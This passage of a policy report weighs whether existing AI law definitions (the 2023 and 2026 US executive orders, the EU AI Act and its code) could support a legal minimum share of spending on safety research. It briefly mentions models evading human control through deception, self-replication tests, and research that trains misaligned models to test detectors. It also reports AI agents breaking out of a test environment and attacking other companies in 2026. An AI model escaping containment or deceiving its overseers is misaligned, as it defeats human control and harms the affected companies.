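# Existing legal definitions of AI red-teaming, catastrophic risk and safety testing

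## What a safety research floor is and what its definition must do

A safety research floor, or research floor for short, is a legal duty on developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to devote at least a set share of their resources to safety research, meaning work that seeks new knowledge or methods for making AI systems less dangerous. No legislature appears to have enacted one. Since 2023, governments have produced laws and official documents about dangerous AI whose definitions a drafter might want to reuse. Some define red-teaming, which is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. Others define catastrophic risk or specify which models are large enough to need special rules. Legislators often borrow definitions through incorporation by reference, in which a new law takes its definition from an existing document.

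The US executive order of October 2023, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were not written to support a safety research floor. If their definitions cannot support one, that is not a criticism of the people who drafted them.

### The fraction

Arithmetically, a floor is a fraction with a minimum value $f$:

$$\frac{\text{qualifying activity}}{\text{total resources}} \geq f$$

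Qualifying activity is the work that the statute allows a developer to count, and total resources are what the statute measures that work against. A developer can reach almost any required percentage, $f$, if it has enough freedom to count more work as qualifying or to leave resources out of the total. Public argument still tends to focus on the percentage.

The choice of denominator can determine whether a company meets the floor. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI company that uses 50 percent of its compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) for capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able. It uses another 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Safety research is then 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute. If the law set a floor of 8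 percent, this company would violate it if the floor applied to all compute but comply if it applied only to research compute.

A statute could set the floor in compute, money or staff time. Compute is physical and its use leaves traces. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a workload is training a model or running one. But an hour on an old chip provides less computation than an hour on a new one. Measuring money would include salaries and outside grants, which a count of chips misses. Measuring staff time would give proper weight to researchers who need few chips, but it depends on how honestly people fill in timesheets. A developer free to choose its unit would presumably choose the one that makes its safety work look largest.

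### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known attempt to set such a share was voluntary. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It said the team's work did not include existing efforts to make current models safer, or work on misuse, disinformation, bias and similar harms.

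OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who agreed that it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team relied on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more between reviews. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes later reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told them that it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profit-making work. The two sets of sources may overlap, but Leike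 also complained publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

So the team did not get enough computing power. An auditor could not have determined whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the pledge.

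The words "secured to date" widen the gap further, because they fix the denominator at July 2023 while the company keeps growing. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's compute use doubles every year. If it uses 1 unit in the first year, it uses 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units over four years.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything the company uses | 3.0 units | 20% |
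| 20% of the original stock, every year | 0.8 units | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original stock, every year | 0.2 units | 1.3% |

The bottom row falls within the 1 to 2 percent range that the team's members described as an abandoned promise. Actual growth can be faster, which would reduce the lower figures further. Gan reports that compute spending at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

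The description of the work that counts toward the 20 percent also changed. In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), US senators asked whether the company would honor its commitment of 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". That description is looser than the original purpose of aligning superintelligent systems, and it omits the date at which the total was fixed. On 1 August 2024, in a post reproduced by NDTV, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as one to "safety efforts across the entire company". In OpenAI's defense, the original announcement did say that the company expected many teams to contribute, so it did not reserve the compute for the Superalignment team alone. But nothing in that announcement supports widening the purpose from superintelligence to safety in general, and under Altman's wording a routine check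 on the current version of ChatGPT would seem to count.

### A third of the research budget

The day before Kahn's article appeared, *Science* published a much larger proposal. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Their proposed minimum is a share of the research budget, so customers' use of the models is not part of the calculation.

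They also listed the work they meant, which OpenAI had done only in outline. One group of topics is meant to make AI reliably safe: overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output, making them behave predictably in new situations (robustness), understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, and preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory. Another group supports regulation and damage control, with better ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and hidden goals, methods of risk assessment, and defenses against AI-enabled attacks.

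The list was written as a research agenda, not a legal test. Comparing it with OpenAI's pledge shows how far two sincere accounts of safety work can differ. A project to reduce bias in a chatbot counts towards the third that Bengio and colleagues want, but OpenAI expressly placed such work outside the Superalignment effort. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has returned to compute as the measure, proposing a minimum share for safety research that developers would have to conduct transparently.

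### Four jobs for a definition

Legal definitions serve different purposes. Some determine who a law covers. California and New York, for example, single out developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Others specify what a developer must do when the law requires it to test a model or assess a risk. Definitions can also grant an exemption, for instance to academic research, or determine what spending counts, as tax codes do when they define the research expenses that earn a credit. Recent AI laws mostly define who is covered and what they must do, but a safety research floor cannot work without a definition of what spending counts.

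A definition of testing that works well in a legal duty to test may work badly in a safety research floor, because the developer's incentive reverses. A company with a duty to test its models saves money by reading "testing" narrowly, but if it has a research quota to fill and testing counts towards it, it will read the word as broadly as it can. Drafters who worry about narrow readings tend to leave their lists open, with phrases like "including but not limited to". An open list helps a regulator enforce a duty by covering tests the drafters forgot, but under a floor it helps the company count more of its work towards the quota.

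### Risks, tests and research

Many of the definitions in AI law describe a risk rather than an activity a company can spend money on. In the law of California, New York and Illinois, catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of mass casualties, or of damage above one billion dollars, from certain listed behaviors of a model. Red-teaming is an activity, so its dates, equipment and costs can be identified. A drafter can turn the risk into an activity with a phrase such as "research intended to reduce catastrophic risk", but most disputes will then be about the meaning of "research", "intended" and "reduce", which the borrowed definition of catastrophic risk does not clarify.

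For a floor, the most important distinction between activities is the one between safety testing and safety research. Safety testing checks a particular model for dangerous abilities, dangerous behavior or weak safeguards. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra and could not rule out that it had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. An example of safety research is the paper that the Superalignment team released in December 2023, on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. Its subject was a method that other people could try on other models.

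Testing is no less worthwhile than research. The Astra result helped persuade OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks, a bigger effect than most papers have. The case for treating them differently is that developers have their own reasons to test a model before they sell it, and often a legal duty as well, so a floor that testing can satisfy may not lead to any additional work. Some people would accept that. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach that, in Kahn's account, put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. A legislature could agree with them and choose to count testing, but it should not do so by accident because it borrowed a definition of red-teaming.

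Research and testing are also hard to tell apart by name. Bengio and colleagues count inventing better evaluations as research, since current ones can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that a model lacks it. Running an existing evaluation on a new model is testing. OpenAI's 2023 plan used the term "adversarial testing" for deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its techniques would catch them. That is research by any ordinary standard, but the EU AI Act uses the same term for red-teaming.

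### Five tests

A definition that is to hold up a floor should pass five tests.

1. Does the definition describe an activity? A definition of a harm, or of a class of models, fails here however precise it is, because a developer cannot record hours, chips or dollars against it.

2. Does it reach research as well as routine testing? Constantin reports that a monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. For every 100 units of that work the company spends another 20 on watching it, so monitoring takes up 20 of 120 units, or a sixth. If a statute counted monitoring, and the system covered everything the company did, it would satisfy a 15 percent floor without a single research project.

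3. Does it separate safety from capability work? Robustness is on the list that Bengio and colleagues drew up, but a model that copes better with new situations is also a better product. Gan's model gives some idea of the stakes, though only within a scenario whose dangers are assumed. When safety work does not advance capability, fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, compared with choosing them in full knowledge. When safety work does advance capability, the penalty can reach 5.9 points.

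4. Can the activity be measured? Anthropic told investors, in a filing that Gan quotes, that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute rests on best-effort labels for a single week. A company can improve its bookkeeping, and a law could make it do so, but only if the definition tells the bookkeeper which jobs to record.

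5. Does it resist relabelling? Accurate meters do not help if the developer chooses the label. While OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in August 2026, the company ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. With a floor to meet, it could enter those jobs in its books as safety research and have a decent argument for doing so. It could make nearly as good an argument for calling them testing, or ordinary model development.

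## The US executive orders of 2023 and 2026

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can place duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. The order defines 33 terms, including "AI red-teaming", "watermarking" and "self-healing network", but not "safety", "testing" or "research". Only the definition of AI red-teaming, in section 3(d), is a serious candidate for use in a research floor.

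### The wording of section 3(d)

The first of the definition's two sentences defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. The second describes usual practice, in which dedicated red teams use adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful outputs and undesirable behavior.

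To see which words bind, imagine a test that lacks the feature in question and ask whether it would still fit.

| Words in section 3(d) | Binding? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "structured" | Yes | Aimless poking at a chatbot is out, though the order sets no minimum of structure |
| "testing effort to find" | Yes | Repairs are out; a test that finds no fault is in |
| "flaws and vulnerabilities" | Yes | Defects with no bearing on security are in |
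| "in an AI system" | Yes | Any product that uses AI even in part is in |
| "often in a controlled environment" | No | Tests on a live product are in |
| "in collaboration with developers of AI" | No | Outsiders working alone are in |
| "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams'" | No | Ordinary engineers are in |
| "adversarial methods" | No | A checklist with no imagined attacker is in |

The binding words are loose. A written plan would probably make a test "structured", and a company can write a plan for almost any test it already runs. "Effort" is wider than "test" and seems to include choosing a target, writing the attack prompts and reading the results. It is less clear whether it covers building a new tool that generates attacks, because the builder wants to find flaws but is not yet testing anything. Repairs more clearly fall outside the definition, because Section 4.2 of the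 order lists red-team results separately from the "associated measures" that a company takes to meet safety objectives.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The definition also covers "flaws", which is a broader term, and its examples are broader still. They include "limitations", such as a translation model's poor Hungarian, and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The system does not have to be large or dangerous, because section 3(e) defines an AI system as any software, hardware, tool or utility that operates "in whole or in part using AI". A planned search for errors in a spam filter would therefore qualify as red-teaming.

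A court might read the definition more narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to limit a much broader statutory definition. The defendant had spread irritant chemicals where a rival would touch them. A regulator could similarly argue that "red-teaming" implies an adversary, even if the definition permits testing without one. That argument is reasonable, but a drafter who wants red-teaming to involve an adversary would do better to include that requirement in the definition.

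### What the order used the term for

Section 4.1 directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to issue advisory guidelines within 270 days that would enable developers to carry out red-teaming. NIST was also to help make testing environments available.

Section 4.2 affected companies directly. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, and told the Commerce Department to require certain developers to report to the government on a continuing basis. Developers had to describe their training activities and the security around them, state who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and provide red-team results with a description of what they had done to meet safety objectives.

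Until NIST finished its guidelines, the reports had to cover any red-team tests the company had run on four subjects:

- whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and help exploit them;
- whether people could use it to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

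This was a duty to report the results of any tests a company had run. Neither section required a private developer to do red-teaming. The breadth of the definition therefore affected how much a company had to disclose.

The reporting duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) defines these as models trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision (learning from raw data that no person has labeled), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. Such a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order's three examples are making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and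 exploiting vulnerabilities across many targets; and evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer added technical safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

The four subjects for interim reports do not match these three dangers. They include self-replication, which is close to the worry about lost control, but not chemical weapons, nuclear weapons or deception. The list therefore leaves out tests of whether a model would deceive its overseers, which are among the tests closest to safety research.

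Since nobody can read "serious risk" off a spec sheet, section 4.2(b) supplied numbers for use until Commerce set its own. A model fell under the duty if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report too. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, shared network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The general model threshold and the cluster threshold fit together:

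$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

At full theoretical speed, a cluster just large enough to report could thus take under two weeks to train a model just large enough to report. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer. These figures measure the model and the machines, not the compute a developer used for red-teaming, which the order did not require anyone to report.

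### An umbrella term

Soon after Biden signed the order, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law pointed out that its definition of AI red-teaming was wider than the one used in computer security, where red-teaming traditionally means imitating an attacker who tries to break through an organization's defenses. The definition in section 3(d) does not require an attack or a security problem. Geiger and Chopra described the order's use of the term as an umbrella for potentially many kinds of tests.

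Geiger and Chopra gave examples of practices that might be called red-teaming. Penetration testing is an authorized attempt to break into a system. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report, and a vulnerability disclosure program gives them a channel for reporting. Automated scanning checks software for known weaknesses without much human judgment. These practices share a purpose but use different methods, and Geiger and Chopra warned against substituting one for another. Their concern was that companies might run a red-team exercise and skip the rest. A minimum requirement for red-teaming raises a different concern, that a company could record a subscription to a scanning service as red-teaming.

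The same two writers also welcomed the definition's breadth. An AI model can do harm with no attacker present, for example by giving dangerous advice or treating applicants differently by race, and a definition limited to break-ins would leave such failures untested. They described an emerging practice of "guardrail hacking", in which people write prompts that push a model into discrimination, false calculations or abuse. A White House-endorsed public event at the DEF CON 31 hacking conference took this approach. They objected that the order had too little about independent researchers, who might not have the legal protections that cover good-faith security research, such as the exemption from US copyright law's ban on circumventing digital locks.

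The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for security researchers, made a similar argument in comments to NIST. It called testing a key safeguard against bias, inaccuracy and poor security, but only one part of a program that also needs risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans.

The case for a broad definition of red-teaming is persuasive when the purpose is to find a model's flaws, since a government that wants to know about dangerous behavior has little reason to care whether the tester was posing as a criminal. The case is much weaker when the purpose is to decide which spending counts. The EU AI Act's term, "adversarial testing", at least implies an adversary.

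### NIST's wording and the proposed reporting rule

NIST's guidance did not, on the whole, narrow the term, although Geiger and Chopra had thought it might. NIST's general security glossary describes a red team as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organization. Special Publication 800-218A, NIST's July 2024 guide to secure software development for generative AI, adopted the order's definition. The *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), published the same month, instead described AI red-teaming as an evolving practice of exercises, often held in a controlled environment and with developers, that look for potential adverse behavior or outcomes and how they could occur, and that stress-test safeguards.

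Unlike section 3(d), that last version includes finding out how a failure could occur, which is closer to science than recording that it occurred. An engineer who notes that a model gave instructions for a poison has tested the model, but working out why the safeguard failed may reveal something that applies to other models. However, the *Generative AI Profile* keeps the word "often" and accepts red-teaming by members of the public with no technical training, so it gives a drafter no firmer outer limit than the order does.

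The old security definition is more useful for accounting than either of the newer ones because it describes people. A company can list a red team's members, their salaries and the hours they worked, while an "effort" or an "exercise" may draw on half the engineering department for an afternoon.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have turned the interim reporting duty into a regular one. Companies that planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations or had large clusters would have had to send quarterly notices. The bureau repeated the order's definition of AI red-teaming almost word for word, including "often" and "most often", but raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

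One federal agency had nearly made the definition part of binding regulation, and it had seen no need to narrow it. The rule was meant to collect information, and a broad term does little harm for that purpose. The bureau asked what tests had shown and what the company had done in response, and it had no reason to ask how many chips or people the tests had used.

### The revocation of January 2025

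President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, records the revocation and notes that some tasks in Trump's later order resemble those in Biden's.

Section 3 of the 2023 order begins "For purposes of this order", so its definitions, including the one in section 3(d), had no legal force once the order was revoked. The reporting duty also lost its basis, and Commerce had not yet finalized its proposed rule. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies work, had reflected the definition in draft guidance on the government's own use of AI, but the Trump administration replaced the finished guidance in April 2025. No federal statute or regulation now in force appears to use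 the 2023 definition, though an agency manual or contract clause that still repeats it is harder to rule out.

Revoking the order did not by itself withdraw NIST's publications, so the order's definition of red-teaming could survive through laws that refer to them. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in consequential decisions, as first passed, offered companies a defense if they discovered and cured a violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming as NIST defines or uses those terms. Colorado later postponed the law, but the clause still illustrates a problem with incorporation by reference. NIST uses "red-teaming" in at least two senses, only one of which requires an adversary, and one of its definitions comes from the revoked order.

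A legislature could still use the wording of section 3(d). Copying it in full would be safer than citing the order, because the order has been revoked and a reader who looks it up may reasonably wonder what legal force it has. Copying would also let the drafter remove the word "often".

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mainly with cyberattacks and, at three pages in the Federal Register, is much shorter than Biden's order. It has no definitions section, and the words "red-teaming", "testing" and "safety" do not appear in it. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as building human values into a system, to AI security, such as protecting systems from outside attack.

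Section 3 creates a category called the "covered frontier model". Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that assesses a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Benchmarking means running a fixed set of tasks and comparing the scores. The agencies also had to choose the threshold above which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. Unlike the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, this one is secret, so a company can't tell from public documents whether its model is covered and has to ask, which the order invites it to do.

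The order then provides for a framework under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may receive it before everyone else. The order does not specify what officials should do with the model. The Congressional Research Service expects them to probe it for offensive and defensive cyber uses, which would be a narrow form of safety testing in the ordinary sense.

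In this arrangement the government does much of the testing. A developer supplies the model, some computing power to run it and perhaps a few engineers to answer questions. Even if a floor statute counted all of that, the total would probably be very small compared with the cost of training. The order's only passage about funding new technical work, Section 2(e), directs the budget office to look for federal grant money for applicants who are "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". This work would make AI better at finding holes in software, which both defenders and attackers want, so by the usual standard it is capability research with a protective use.

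### How voluntary it is

Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that the drafters wanted to avoid anything that looked like government approval. An earlier draft reportedly provided for a voluntary review of up to 90 days before release, while people in the industry pressed for about two weeks. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), accepts that the order is voluntary in form but emphasizes how much administrative machinery it creates. It calls the order this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. That slightly overstates the order's novelty, since the Commerce Department had already signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios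 reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Other observers doubt that a developer is free to refuse. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a power for Congress to override it. There is some evidence for the doubt. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a company that knows this may hesitate to decline. Still, a developer that declines breaks no rule in the order, and the order names no penalty. The Congressional Research Service warns of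 gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. Bills before Congress would make federal testing compulsory.

The framework may contain the definition of testing that the order lacks, but it has not been made public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the administration had finished it by the 1 August deadline but declined to reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so outside observers had expected to see the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for publication, arguing that secrecy favors the biggest companies, which have had a preview,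 over smaller and open-source developers, which mostly have not. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September, and when Conner wrote in mid-October.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes the more technical criticism that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, which already hold security clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money, assess models independently, with agencies making the final decision. This would improve confidence in the benchmark but would not help a floor statute much, because if a law set a company's spending duty by a secret threshold, the public and probably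 most legislators could not tell whether anyone had complied.

At the end of September the administration added a separate accord with AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, names the firms as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that they agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Such auditors could eventually check compliance with a minimum requirement, if a statute defined what to count. Trump also signed an order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces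 'super intelligence'* (2026). Federal drafters who reuse an older definition may now have to specify that the two terms mean the same thing.

### The 2023 definition under the five tests

Executive Order 14409 does not define an activity, so the tests for a research floor can be applied only to section 3(d) of the revoked 2023 order. Section 3(d) passes the test of whether a definition describes an activity, which section 3(k), on dual-use foundation models, would fail.

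The definition covers most routine testing but leaves out most of the research agenda that Bengio and colleagues drew up. Someone who studies how a model represents facts internally, or develops a way for people to supervise a system more capable than they are, is not making a testing effort to find flaws in an AI system. The Superalignment team's experiments with a weaker model controlling a stronger one would also be hard to include, though few people would deny that they were safety research. The case is less clear when researchers deliberately train a misaligned model to see whether their methods detect it. They are looking for flaws in the detection method, and a company could argue that the method is itself an AI system because it is software that uses AI. That argument might succeed, but a statute's central category should not depend on such reasoning.

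Section 3(d) also does not separate safety work from capability work. Its terms "limitations" and "undesirable system behaviors" cover a coding assistant that writes slow programs and a shopping assistant that recommends a competitor's product. People who find these faults are improving a product. Limiting the definition to flaws connected with the three dangers in section 3(k) would remove most of the problem, although testing a model for hacking ability can also show its developer how to make it better at hacking.

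The computing power used in a red-teaming effort can be measured, but the result depends on where the effort begins and ends. Suppose a developer spends 4,000 chip-hours training a model to attack its chatbot, 1,000 running the attacks, and 2,000 retraining the chatbot to resist them. The 1,000 hours count on any reading. The 2,000 hours of retraining do not, even though they are the part that makes the chatbot safer. The 4,000 hours could be counted or left out, so one accountant could honestly report 1,000 hours and another 5,000. They would disagree less if the developer's red team were a fixed group with its own computing budget, but section 3(d) mentions such teams only as the usual practice.

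The definition's main weakness is that a developer could relabel its ordinary quality checks as red-teaming by writing a plan for them and calling them structured, without hiring anyone or running any new tests. Biden's order partly discouraged this through a reporting duty that served another purpose. A developer that described a test as red-teaming on one of the listed dangers had to send the results to the government, so using the label more freely meant disclosing more. A minimum standard that copied the definition without the reporting duty would lose that safeguard.

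## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It obliges developers of the most capable models to run adversarial tests, whereas President Biden's executive order only made companies report whatever red-team tests they had run. Most of the Act's articles concern AI systems in products or in sensitive decisions such as hiring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The strictest duties in that chapter apply only to models with "systemic risk".

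The articles on these models are short, and a code of practice from July 2025 supplies most of the detail. The code's provisions on staff, money and compute may come closer than any other existing rule to a research floor, though they set no minimum share.

### Systemic risk

The definition in Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, sets three conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them.

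The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that was among the best in 2024 may have no high-impact capabilities in 2026, even though it can do as much damage as before. The word "specific" narrows the term further. If a much weaker model could write equally good phishing emails, it is hard to call phishing a risk specific to the strongest models.

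The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Even a model with wide reach must carry some prospect of harm, because Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

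Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products. A hidden flaw in a model built into ten thousand companies' software is an obvious case. A single group using a model to design a pathogen fits the phrase less well, but the code of practice lists biological attacks among the systemic risks.

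A company could argue for years about whether its model meets this definition, so Article 51 supplies a number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The smallest computing cluster that Biden's order would have covered could, at full theoretical speed, reach that figure in little more than a day:

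$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}$$

The Act calls a developer that puts a model on the market a provider. A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, after its model crosses the threshold, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the factors it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the model's autonomy and its reach, which is presumed to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

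In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the code of practice said they had written the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, because the definition depends on matching the most advanced models. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations suited that purpose when only a handful of models exceeded it, but the chairs warned that it might not for much longer. The Commission can change the number without new legislation.

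### Whether the term is too open

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that this part of the Act turns uncertainty about AI into a legal category without reducing it. In finance, where the term is older, systemic risk is the risk that one institution's failure will bring down others connected to it. The AI Act uses the term for harms that arise from a model's interaction with the outside world, such as the erosion of democratic processes. These harms are harder to observe and count. Lawmakers added the concept late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared, and Carey thinks they used it as a placeholder because they did not know what these models would do.

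He identifies three consequences. Scientific uncertainty becomes legal uncertainty, because nobody can say in advance what the law covers. Private companies decide much of what counts as a systemic risk, because they carry out the assessments. And because the Act separates models from the systems built on them, a dangerous system can escape close supervision if it is outside the Act's listed high-risk categories. He also objects that the Act classifies a model as either having systemic risk or not, which abandons the graded approach it uses elsewhere.

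There is a reasonable case for the open term. The Commission proposed the Act almost two years before ChatGPT, and a closed list of dangers from that time would probably have contained nothing about software agents that break out of a test environment and attack other companies, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026. A closed list also lets a company argue that a new danger from its model isn't covered. Carey objects to the concept but still wants general-purpose models regulated. The code of practice meets part of his objection by naming four risks that every signatory has to assess, scaling the scrutiny to the risk, and telling signatories to consider the systems into which others may integrate a model.

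His point about delegation still largely holds under the code, because signatories write their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and apply them to their own models.

An open-ended term like "systemic risk" is easier to defend in a duty to look for risks than in a rule about spending. The code gives privacy, discrimination, damage to the environment, non-human welfare and hateful content as examples of harms that signatories must consider when they compile their lists of risks. If a rule required minimum spending on "research on systemic risk", a social media company that also trains models could argue that much of its content moderation research counts.

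### The duty to test

Article 55(1) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The evaluation must use "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the "state of the art". It must also include documented adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

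That aim makes the duty narrower than the 2023 US definition of red-teaming, since a search for ordinary product faults has no evident connection with a systemic risk. The words "standardised" and "state of the art" can also conflict, because the best test for a newly discovered danger is often too new for any standards body to have reviewed it. A developer that invents such tests is doing safety research, but it is not yet following a standardised protocol.

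Article 3 had 68 definitions when the Act passed, but none of them defined adversarial testing. Annex XI, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep, comes closest to defining it. A provider of a model with systemic risk must describe its evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria, metrics and method for finding limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its measures for internal or external "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)" and for adapting the model, including alignment and fine-tuning. Red-teaming is the only example of adversarial testing that the annex gives.

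The same annex requires providers to record the computing resources used to train the model, for instance as a number of operations, and the training time. It does not require them to record the resources used in testing. Providers must therefore already record one of the larger components of the denominator for a floor on testing resources, but not the numerator.

### The code's risks and tests

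The Safety and Security chapter is one of three in the code. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments, divided into more specific "measures". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

Before it releases a model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Every signatory has to include four risks:

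- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
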